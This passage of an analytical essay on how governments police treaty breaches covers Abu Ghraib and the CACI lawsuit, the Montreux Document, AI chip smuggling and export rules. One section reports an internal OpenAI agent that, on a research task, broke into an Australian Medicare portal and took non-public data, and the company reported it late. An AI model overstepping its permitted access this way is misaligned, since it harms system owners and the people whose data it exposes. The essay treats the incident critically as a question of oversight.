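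Army generals Antonio Taguba and George Fay led the main inquiries. They and their staff interviewed more than 200 people and collected over 9,000 documents. Taguba concluded that Steven Stefanowicz, CACI's deputy manager at the prison, had allowed or instructed guards to "set conditions" for interrogations in ways that broke the Army's rules. He wrote that Stefanowicz "clearly knew his instructions equated to physical abuse". Fay testified that Stefanowicz had told guards to use dogs to frighten detainees.

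CACI's head office received reports of abuse in October 2003 and did nothing to stop it, according to the court. The company has always denied responsibility. Nine interrogators and interpreters who had questioned the men suing CACI said no such abuse took place.

### Individual misconduct or policy from above

The Bush administration blamed a small number of soldiers. In August 2004, a panel under James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, partly supported this view. It found no evidence that senior officials had a policy of abuse, but it assigned some responsibility to higher levels of command.

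In 2008 the Senate Armed Services Committee found that interrogators in Iraq began to use nudity, stress positions and dogs only after officials had approved these methods for Afghanistan and Guantánamo Bay. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved them for Guantánamo in December 2002 and withdrew the approval six weeks later. In September 2003 the American commander in Iraq, Ricardo Sanchez, authorised dogs and stress positions, but military lawyers objected and he replaced the policy within a month. Interrogators who moved between the prisons had reason to be confused about the rules.

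CACI's defence partly supports the committee. The company told the appeals court that treatment the plaintiffs called torture was "approvable" under the Army's rules, though it did not argue that the government had authorised the specific acts. The best evidence would be the interrogation plans the Army approved for each detainee, but the government withheld them as state secrets.

No known policy allowed the beatings and sexual assaults. The Army opened a criminal investigation in January 2004, soon after a soldier handed over photographs of the abuse and more than three months before the public saw them. That response suggests that the worst acts were closer to those of Healey's rogue unit, whose leaders mean to prevent what it does. The use of dogs, nudity and stress positions was different because commanders had recently approved similar methods. Abuse that began with orders could thus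 occur in the same prison as abuse that commanders had failed to police. Any abuse by soldiers was legally the conduct of the United States, whatever their instructions.

### Who faced punishment

| Person or group | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Graner | Guard at Abu Ghraib | Sentenced to ten years in prison |
| Ivan Frederick | Guard at Abu Ghraib | Sentenced to eight years in prison |
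| Nine other soldiers | Guards, dog handlers and intelligence staff at Abu Ghraib | Convicted, with sentences of up to three years |
| Thomas Pappas | Colonel in charge of military intelligence at the prison | Reprimand and $8,000 fine |
| Janis Karpinski | General in charge of the military police | Demotion to colonel |
| CACI's interrogators | Contractors at Abu Ghraib | No charges |
| David Passaro | CIA contractor at an Army base in Afghanistan | Sentenced to more than eight years for beating a detainee, who died |
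| Mitchell and Jessen | Designers of the CIA's techniques | No charges; settled a civil suit in 2017 |
| John Yoo and Jay Bybee | Justice Department lawyers behind the first memorandum | A finding of professional misconduct, which a senior official overruled |

The Justice Department said in 2009 that it would not prosecute anyone who had relied in good faith on its legal advice. It investigated possible abuse that went beyond that advice, but Attorney General Eric Holder closed the case without charges on 30 August 2012. Passaro went to prison because the beating went beyond anything the government had approved, whereas the psychologists did what the CIA wanted and the agency paid for their legal defence. This difference is strong evidence that the CIA programme was an ordered breach, since a government seldom punishes people for following its instructions.

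No contractor from Abu Ghraib faced charges, which is harder to explain. American courts had clear power to try the Defense Department's contractors for crimes abroad, but CACI's interrogators worked under an Interior Department contract. Congress closed that gap in October 2004. The torture law already covered Americans acting under official authority abroad, so prosecutors could have used it, though they may have lacked the evidence. In August 2004 the Army gave CACI another contract for interrogators in Iraq.

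### *Al Shimari v. CACI*

With no criminal case against the company, former detainees sued it in 2008 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over certain violations of international law. They could not sue the government, which has sovereign immunity. Other detainees had already sued Titan, which supplied interpreters at Abu Ghraib. That case failed in court, but Titan's successor paid $5.28 million in 2012 to settle with 71 former prisoners.

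The three remaining plaintiffs argued that CACI's employees had conspired with soldiers to "soften up" detainees for questioning. They did not claim that the employees had touched them. CACI replied that the Army had borrowed its staff and controlled their work, so the Army alone should be held responsible for them. That argument would also have strengthened the case that the state directed the abuse.

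A first trial began in April 2024 and ended without a verdict. In November a second jury found CACI liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and awarded each man $14 million. The verdict does not mean that the Army lacked control, because the jurors may well have thought that both the Army and CACI had the power to direct the interrogators. When they asked whether control meant "full control or some control", the judge told them to decide whether the Army alone had that power or both did.

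The appeals court upheld the verdict on 12 March 2026 by two votes to one. It reasoned that CACI's failures in Virginia over hiring, training and reports of abuse themselves violated duties under the Convention. That reasoning was bold because the Convention places those duties on states. The same failures support at least as strongly the argument that the United States failed to prevent torture.

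The plaintiffs' victory lasted five months. On 23 June the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims for violations of international norms, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) explains. The justices left open only claims that match three eighteenth-century offences: piracy, attacks on ambassadors' rights and violations of safe conduct. The plaintiffs replied that CACI resembled a pirate because it had sought profit through cruelty, without a government's authority and outside any foreign government's jurisdiction, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). On 28 August the Fourth Circuit withdrew its earlier opinion and ordered the case dismissed without revisiting the facts.

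The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents the three men, announced in *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) that they had asked the Court on 30 November to restore the verdict. The centre says theirs is the only suit by victims of American torture after 2001 to reach trial. Unless the Court agrees, they will have no judgment against the company and no way to sue the government. That would be hard to reconcile with the enforceable right to compensation in Article 14.

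### The Montreux Document

Seventeen states, including the United States, China and Iraq, endorsed the Montreux Document on private military and security companies in September 2008. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had led the talks. The document's first part restates existing law, and its second lists about 70 good practices. It is not a treaty and creates no new duties.

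The Montreux Document divides responsibility among the state that hires a company, the state where the company works and the state where it is based. At Abu Ghraib the United States hired the company, was its home state and controlled the territory as an occupying power, so it could not pass the duty to anyone else. Under the document, a state that hires a contractor remains bound by its own obligations and must investigate and, where required, prosecute serious crimes. It should also check the company's past conduct, require proper training and make sure that its own courts can try the staff. The United States had neglected much of this in Iraq.

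The document also says that hiring a company does not by itself make a state responsible for everything the company does. The usual rules of attribution still apply, and they depend on facts that a contract may not reveal. CACI's contract put its interrogators under military direction, yet Taguba found that Stefanowicz had given guards instructions that the Army's rules did not allow. Mitchell and Jessen's company was also private, but cabinet members had discussed the methods it sold to the CIA, and government lawyers had approved them. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need the interrogation plans, the reports that reached headquarters and the records of what officials did next. Governments can keep all three secret, as they can their contracts with hackers for hire.

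## Policing AI companies now: smuggled chips, rented computing and late reports

No treaty yet limits AI development, so no state can have breached one. But governments already have rules for the companies that such a treaty would have to restrain, and their record of enforcing them gives some idea of how well they could keep a promise about those companies. The main test so far is the American effort, begun in October 2022, to stop advanced chips for training and running AI models from reaching China. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the best chips, and fairly few firms build them into servers. Those firms are much easier to watch than the village workshops that made CFC-11, yet banned chips have reached China in large numbers.

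### Who needs a licence, and what sellers must know

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls on chips. Anyone sending a chip above a set level of performance to China, or to another country under a US arms embargo, needs a licence. A sale to a buyer elsewhere also needs one if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those countries. The controls still apply after the first sale, so a distributor in Malaysia that resells a server containing these chips to a Chinese firm needs a licence too.

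The US government has repeatedly changed which chips it allows companies to sell to China. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and a few months later it let sales resume. That December President Trump agreed to allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. A trader could therefore go to prison for exporting a chip that Nvidia might get permission to sell a year later.

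The rules for the rest of the world have been just as unsettled. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until 19 November 2026. On the same day, the administration began requiring licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass the chips on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

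Many of a seller's duties depend on what it knows about the buyer. American export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a seller consciously disregards the facts or avoids learning them. A server company that takes a huge order from a new firm with no data centre therefore takes a legal risk if it doesn't ask questions. To win a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove that the seller broke the law wilfully.

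Chip factories face a stricter test. In 2024 analysts found a component made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, inside a processor from Huawei, which American rules barred TSMC from supplying. TSMC had apparently made it for a different Chinese customer. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out new customer checks for factories and chip packagers. A factory must now presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is meant for data centres and needs a licence, unless it can show otherwise. Because the factory carries the burden of proof, ignorance is a much weaker excuse. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to rebut the presumption.

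### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on reported cases and on assumptions about how much smuggling goes unreported.

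In July 2025 the Financial Times concluded from contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened the controls that spring. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be some 33,000 chips. If the trade continued at that pace all year, the total would be close to the think tank's median. But black-market prices were probably higher, and servers contain other expensive parts, so the true number may have been lower. The same month, former American officials told Bloomberg that there were only about 25,000 restricted chips in the whole country.

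These figures are far less reliable than the estimates of Chinese CFC-11, which scientists based on air measurements. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its servers contain smuggled, licensed or Chinese chips.

### Prosecutions and a small enforcement agency

American prosecutors brought few chip smuggling cases before 2025, but they have since brought several large ones.

| Case | What prosecutors alleged | Result when announced |
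|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | Two people exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips | Arrests and charges |
| Florida, November 2025 | Four people exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and tried to export newer ones | Charges |
| Texas, December 2025 | A network exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | Guilty pleas from one company and its owner; charges against two others |
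| New York, March 2026 | A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others diverted servers to China, from sales of about $2.5 billion to a firm in Southeast Asia | Charges |

Most of these are accusations that were untested in court when prosecutors announced them. The New York case matters most for judging the scale of the trade. The Texas network's $160 million would buy perhaps 5,000 chips, a small fraction of the think tank's median estimate for a single year. If the New York prosecutors are right, a single channel handled many times that amount, which makes the higher estimates of smuggling more plausible.

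The defendants in these cases mostly used false paperwork and intermediaries in other countries, much as Li Fangwei allegedly did to supply Iran. Finding them requires inspectors abroad, and the United States has had very few. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that the Bureau of Industry and Security had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the bureau's annual budget from $191 million to $235 million for 2026, which is less than Nvidia's sales in a day. That money has to cover every controlled product, from machine tools to chemicals.

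A government that chooses such a small budget is partly responsible for what its inspectors miss. The United States wants this ban to work and regards it as vital to national security, yet it spent little on enforcement for the first three years. If governments underfund enforcement of a future AI treaty in the same way, a lack of inspectors will not show that they secretly want their companies to break it.

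Other governments can choose to help. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving suppliers about where servers would end up. Ministers said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and were worth about $390 million. Singapore had no duty to enforce American export rules, so it relied on its own fraud law.

### What Nvidia knew

Nvidia has a commercial interest in loose controls, and for years it played down the smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. But on 3 December 2026, before the Senate Banking Committee, he told the chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) noted that Huang had not acknowledged this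 before.

Huang said that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips or violated export controls. Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's chips. Huang said that Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled any but had not found proof, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, which is a reason for suspicion but does not prove smuggling.

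The Justice Department is also investigating, AP reported. The department can demand documents that journalists never see, so its findings should carry more weight than those of the company's inquiry into its own customer.

The best evidence of what Nvidia knew may be in the Commerce Department's files. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reported that a Republican senator had demanded the department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company about Megaspeed. If officials warned Nvidia and it kept selling, its claim of ignorance would be much weaker. But such a warning would also show that the government knew of the danger, and the senators would then want to know why it let the sales continue. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

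Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already raised that question in her opening statement. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records her accusing Huang of putting profit before national security and asking "why our government let him do that". Warren opposes the administration and was making a political case, but the administration's closeness to the company is not in dispute. Huang testified that President Trump had called twice during Huang's brief absence in November. Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials give Nvidia's board assurances about Huang's return. Nothing public shows that this affected any investigation, but it means the government was helping to restore the head of a company whose compliance it had to police.

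### Computing rented from abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting computing power over the internet from a cloud provider in Malaysia or Singapore, so the chips don't have to move.

For years American law generally allowed a data centre that lawfully had chips to rent them to a Chinese customer, although sellers needed licences to ship chips to many places. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, called both smuggling and remote access in Southeast Asia unacceptable. But much of the renting was legal, so it is unfair to count it as evidence that companies were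 ignoring the law.

The law changed on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. An overseas data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs a licence at that point. Centres that already had such customers when the law changed have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

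The rule measures computing by total processing performance, which multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The threshold is 12 million. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That limit is far below what companies use to train the best models, so it also applies to many ordinary commercial customers. A provider can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between connected sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share resources and work as a unit. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must check their customers, including for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

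The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users. But the same chips can run a recommender or train a language model. A provider knows how much computing it has sold and can often learn from company records who owns the customer, but it may have to take the customer's word for what the software does.

The rule concerns chips sent to data centres abroad, so a Chinese company that rents from a data centre inside the United States appears to fall outside it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs, but it had not finalised the proposal when President Biden left office a year later. Without a general duty like this, checks on foreign customers depend largely on sanctions law and each provider's own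 policies.

The November rule may also change. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect at once but remains open to public comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over how to combine linked data centres, and considers some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge. In Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would add control over remote access to the export statute itself. Two other bills deal with physical chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales to China.

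It is also odd that the rule's writers were, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than the agency that must enforce it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen before (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). This suggests that the White House wanted the rule more than the Commerce Department did, which would be a bad sign for enforcement.

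The United States can't inspect every data centre in Southeast Asia itself, so the rule puts pressure on governments there. According to the rule, the Commerce Department will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. Malaysia and Singapore therefore risk punishment for tolerating conduct that no treaty requires them to stop.

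### What Beijing ordered, tolerated or discouraged

Public evidence shows that parts of the Chinese state bought restricted chips, but not that the Chinese leadership ordered anyone to smuggle them. In January 2024 Reuters reported, based on tender documents, that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had acquired small batches of restricted Nvidia chips since the ban. Such a body may buy from a local supplier without asking how the chips arrived, but it almost certainly knows that the United States restricts them.

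Local governments knew of larger plans. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported, partly from investment approvals issued by local authorities, that Chinese companies intended to put more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in the western deserts, mainly in Xinjiang. The approvals show that officials were willing to approve projects that could hardly go ahead without breaking American law. They are not evidence that the companies ever got the chips, and developers may have exaggerated to attract money.

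In the summer of 2025 Beijing began to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips, including lawful ones. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers had begun checking for Nvidia chips at major ports and had extended the checks to chips smuggled in violation of American controls. The newspaper said they had previously let such chips in if the importer paid the duty.

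If that report is right, Beijing had been tolerating the trade and could restrict it when it wanted to. It had no reason to help Washington. It probably acted to create demand for Chinese chips such as Huawei's, and perhaps also because it feared foreign surveillance. Given these motives, it may relax the checks whenever Chinese chips are in short supply.

Lawmakers are investigating Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive who is suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang denied giving her sensitive company information and did not believe she was a spy. Even if she had such ties, that would not establish that Chinese intelligence arranged any shipments.

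None of this puts China in breach of a treaty. It has never promised to enforce American export controls, which it considers illegitimate, and a Chinese firm that buys a smuggled chip may have broken no Chinese law apart from customs rules. By contrast, a UN resolution obliged China to stop supplies such as the missile parts that Li Fangwei allegedly sold to Iran. Beijing's tolerance of chip smuggling is therefore poor evidence of how it would treat its own promises about AI. The customs campaign is better evidence of its abilities, since a state that can find Nvidia chips in its ports could probably find them in its data centres.

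### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

Chip smuggling is deliberate, even if the manufacturer is unaware of it. But in June 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, broke into an Australian government website without being told to.

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the country's health statistics institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to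 parliament.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of what the company described as billions of evaluation and training runs. The company did not tell Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, when it wrote to a public address for security tips. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords.

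For up to 54 days of the delay, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, and better monitoring might have shortened that period. Its security team then knew for at least 29 days without the company reporting it. Some of that time may have gone into checking the facts, but OpenAI later apologised and said it should have responded better, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

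The government was also slow, but by days rather than months. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the email for almost 36 hours and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness in its portal. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI's staff gave the agent a lawful task, and it chose means that looked unlawful. No government or OpenAI manager ordered the break-in. In the earlier cases, somebody always wanted the forbidden result, whether a general, a foam maker or a prison guard, and an investigator could ask who had instructed that person. Here, investigators would learn little by asking what the staff intended. They would learn more by asking what limits the staff put on the agent, how closely they watched it and how soon they reported what it did.

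Existing criminal law may not cover such a case well. It is unclear whether the break-in violated any Australian law, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether that was why OpenAI had escaped charges. He called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

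On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly or to allow independent checks of their models. It also accepted a recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This test resembles the due diligence that international law requires of states.

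The standards would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia, which gives the regulator some leverage over OpenAI. But the agent in the Medicare case was not a product on the Australian market, and Australian inspectors could not watch the company's internal runs. They would still have depended on OpenAI to find and report the incident, or on the United States to make it do so.

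## How to tell an ordered breach from weak policing

Outsiders seldom see the order behind a treaty breach, if there was one, so they have to infer the government's intent from its actions and from evidence that emerges later. Some of the promises in the cases below were political pledges rather than treaties, and the chip controls are only American law, but the same questions apply to them.

| Case | Who acted | Who gained | What the central government knew | How it came to light | How the government reacted | Who faced punishment | Kind of breach |
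|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | The army and Biopreparat | The armed forces | The leadership approved it | Anthrax deaths in 1979, defectors from 1989 | Denial until 1992 | Nobody known | Ordered |
| CFC-11 in China | Small chemical and foam firms | Foam makers | Some illegal production, probably not its scale | Air measurements, then campaigners and reporters | Disputed the scale but inspected firms | Several firms and at least one manager | Unpoliced, with some local protection |
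| Pirated goods in China | Private copiers | Copiers and city treasuries | The trade was in plain view | Open sale, foreign companies' complaints | Large campaigns | Many paid fines, few went to court | Closer to tolerated than unpoliced |
| Unit 61398's hacking | Army officers | State-owned companies | No order is public | A security firm and US prosecutors | Denial | Nobody known | Ordered, though no treaty clearly forbade it |
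| Ring magnets for Pakistan | A state-owned company's subsidiary | The seller and Pakistan | Disputed | Leaked US intelligence | Neither confirmed nor denied the sale | Nobody known | Uncertain |
| M-11 missiles for Pakistan | Chinese companies and agencies | The sellers and Pakistan | Very probably approved the transfers | US intelligence | New promises | Nobody known | Ordered, against a pledge |
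| Li Fangwei's exports | A private broker | Li and Iran | US sanctions had named his company since 2004 | US sanctions and charges | No visible action for ten years | Possibly Li, in 2019 | Tolerated by 2014 |
| Consular notice in the US | State and local police | Nobody obvious | Knew by the late 1990s | Prisoners' governments sued | The president ordered hearings, Congress passed nothing | Nobody | Unpoliced, later tolerated by Congress |
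| Cannabis in the US | States and licensed shops | Shops and state treasuries | Everything | It was public from the start | A written policy of restraint | Few licensed sellers | Tolerated |
| CIA interrogations | CIA officers and contractors | The contractors | Cabinet members approved the methods | Leaks and a Senate inquiry | Secret legal memoranda | None of the designers | Ordered |
| Abu Ghraib | Soldiers and contractors | Nobody obvious | Had approved similar methods elsewhere | A soldier's photographs | Criminal investigation | 11 soldiers, no contractors | Partly ordered, partly unpoliced |
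| Chips smuggled to China | Traders and server sellers | Smugglers and Chinese buyers | Washington knew of smuggling, not its scale | Journalists and prosecutors | Few cases before 2025, more since | A Texas firm and its owner pleaded guilty | Unpoliced by Washington |

### Who notices a breach

Some of these breaches came out within months, while others took more than a decade. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) explains such differences by who can detect a violation and who will publicise it. Victims can detect a violation with little effort if they feel its effect and can see who caused it. An exporter that meets an illegal import barrier knows both, but fishermen may notice that the fish are disappearing without knowing which fleet took too many. It also matters whether the victims' government wants to protect them. Combining these two conditions gives four arrangements.

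| | Victims can easily detect the breach | Victims cannot easily detect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Their government wants to protect them** | Victims detect it and governments complain, as in trade | Treaty organisations inspect, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| **Their government does not, or only partly** | Victims and campaign groups report it, as with human rights | Campaign groups do most of the monitoring, as with many environmental treaties |

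Piracy fits the trade pattern well. Foreign companies saw the fakes, and their governments took the complaint to the World Trade Organization. Dai also anticipated that each company would rather leave the work of documenting a violation to another, because a company that pays for it helps its competitors too. In China, companies with good data also worried about retaliation.

The consular cases are less straightforward, because a prisoner knows he has been arrested but cannot tell that officials failed to give him a notice he has never heard of. Germany learned of the LaGrand brothers' case ten years after their arrest. At Abu Ghraib, the victims knew what the guards were doing to them but were in no position to tell anyone, and the case opened when a soldier handed over photographs.

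Dai classed both armaments and ozone depletion as breaches with latent effects, which alert nobody. The ozone case went much as the theory predicts. Scientists found the emissions, and within weeks a campaign group and a newspaper were pointing to eight factories in China, according to UN Environment (2018). Dai's theory concerns victims, but it extends naturally to physical traces, since a gas that drifts across a border can also reveal a breach if somebody has an instrument in the right place. The rise in CFC-11 became public about five years after it began. The Soviet programme, which left few traces abroad, ran for 14 years after the biological weapons treaty took effect before a senior defector revealed its size. The exception was Sverdlovsk, which left both bodies and spores. Smuggled chips leave no comparable evidence, which is partly why estimates of their number vary more than tenfold.

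The Biological Weapons Convention fits the theory poorly. States are the potential victims of germ warfare and cannot easily detect preparations for it, so they should have wanted a strong inspectorate. But the two superpowers removed inspections from the draft. A government may value keeping its own secrets more than learning its rivals' secrets. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, later coded nearly 200 treaties to study how they provide for information, a broader basis than Dai's few examples.

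Victims and physical traces can show that a breach happened, and sometimes where, but they rarely show who ordered it. Air samples traced one breach to two Chinese provinces, but they could not have shown whether a minister had approved it. Evidence of orders has come mostly from inside governments, through Soviet defectors, Politburo papers and the CIA's own records. Because this evidence is hard to get and a government can hide a breach better than a foam maker can, the known cases are a skewed sample, and ordered breaches are probably more common than they suggest.

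### Signs of a government's hand

The most direct sign of an ordered breach is the use of state money or secret services. At Sverdlovsk the KGB reportedly destroyed hospital records, and the Soviet state paid to keep reserve plants that only an army could use. No private firm could have arranged either. But state employees can use state equipment for their own purposes, as some Chinese army officers apparently did when they hacked for private clients. Security services may also get involved where there is no evidence of a breach, as they reportedly did after the death at the Irkutsk laboratory.

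Asking who profits is useful when the profit is too small to interest a state, or useful only to a state. CFC-11 was typically about $150 a tonne cheaper than the alternatives, according to Plastics Today's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use*. If that means a tonne of the gas, the 14,000 to 28,000 tonnes that eastern China may have made each year saved foam makers only about $2 million to $4 million. Beijing had received hundreds of millions of dollars to comply, so it would have been foolish to order a breach for that. The same question can mislead with smuggled chips, because governments can benefit from breaches they did not arrange. China's AI industry badly wants the chips, but nothing public shows that the leadership ordered the smuggling.

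Some breaches are too large for a government to miss. Yiwu's city government could not have overlooked a market with 24,000 booths. But a breach of many thousands of tonnes can consist of small hidden parts, and a government knows the total only if somebody adds it up. The use of CFC-11 seemed hard to miss, since one seller estimated that it made up 70 per cent of the blowing agent used in China. Yet Plastics Today also reports that one factory kept a stock of the legal substitute "just for show" during inspections, and that the makers of the gas often moved to avoid inspectors.

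A government's response to a specific warning is usually more informative. Liu (2018), in *Karl Lee, where is he now?*, used Chinese court records, company registries and trade data to show that Li Fangwei was still active more than four years after the American charges of 2014. Chinese officials had the same records. But outsiders may not see the response. According to the legal website Lawfare, if China did imprison Li in 2019, it probably did so under a secret deal with Washington. In that case, anyone who took China's later public silence as a sign that it was protecting Li was mistaken.

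A visible response can be just as hard to interpret. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the Chinese embassy in London wrote to *The Guardian* after campaigners named 19 foam companies. The embassy said investigators had found no CFCs at 12 of them and CFC-11 at one, and were still investigating the other six. The campaigners may have been wrong about the 12, the owners may have cleaned up before the inspections, or the inspectors may have been lenient.

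Prosecutions help most when they show which conduct the government punishes and which it allows. American prosecutors charged a CIA contractor whose beating of a detainee went beyond his instructions, but not the psychologists who designed the approved methods. In the Minghe case in China, police also arrested four people from three other provinces who had supplied the CFC-11, according to Cooling Post's *Jail for company boss in first Chinese CFC11 case*. A show trial would not have required police to trace the supply chain. The Abu Ghraib prosecutions, by contrast, were misleading because the conviction of 11 soldiers seemed to confirm that a few guards had misbehaved on their own, although commanders had approved the use of dogs and stress positions.

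Recurrence after a promise to stop is suspicious, particularly if the same organisation is involved. One subsidiary of China's state nuclear company was behind three suspect deals in about four years, and each deal made it less believable that Beijing did not know. But an apparent relapse may have another cause. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimated from about 12,000 air samples that the region still released some 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, each year. These emissions look like a revival of the illegal trade, but factories may lawfully use carbon tetrachloride to make other chemicals, and the study lists machinery and chemical manufacturing as possible sources.

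### Choosing not to know

A government that says it could not stop a breach may have deliberately kept itself weak. *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (Byman 2005), a paper on states that let terrorist groups operate, tries to separate weakness from choice. Byman counts a government as a passive sponsor if it knows about a group and could suppress it but does not. He also counts one that deliberately avoids building the capacity to act, or that misjudges the threat. He excludes Spain, which fought Basque terrorists without defeating them; Indonesia, which did not know before 2001 how much support al-Qaeda had there; and Somalia, whose government was far too weak.

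This definition is too broad for treaty breaches because it includes governments that misjudge the threat, and an honest mistake is not toleration. But Byman is right to include governments that deliberately remain unable to act. He also gives a good reason not to judge a government by its general attitude. Saudi Arabia's rulers were deadly enemies of al-Qaeda, yet they tolerated fundraising in the kingdom by people linked to it. The United States tolerated fundraising for the Provisional Irish Republican Army. According to Byman, governments do this when a cause is popular and poses no direct threat to them, and when they lose little by tolerating it.

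Governments can also win votes by not enforcing a law. Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, studied laws against squatting and street vending in Latin America. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, 60 per cent of poor voters thought a candidate who promised not to enforce such a law served their interests, against 25 per cent for one who planned to enforce it. Holland uses "forbearance" to mean intentional leniency that a government could revoke, which is close to what a tolerated breach requires.

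Holland's work suggests comparing how well a state enforces different laws. A state that simply lacks staff or money enforces all of them poorly, so if a state enforces some laws well and neglects others that are no harder to enforce, the neglect is probably a choice. Chinese market inspectors, for example, looked for pornography and political attacks but gave pirated Hollywood films low priority.

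Holland acknowledges that governments can withdraw resources to avoid enforcing a law, and that states that struggle with routine enforcement can still manage an exceptional crackdown. The second point weakens an argument against Beijing in the CFC-11 case, because China's success in cutting emissions once it sent in special teams does not prove that it could have policed the whole foam industry every year.

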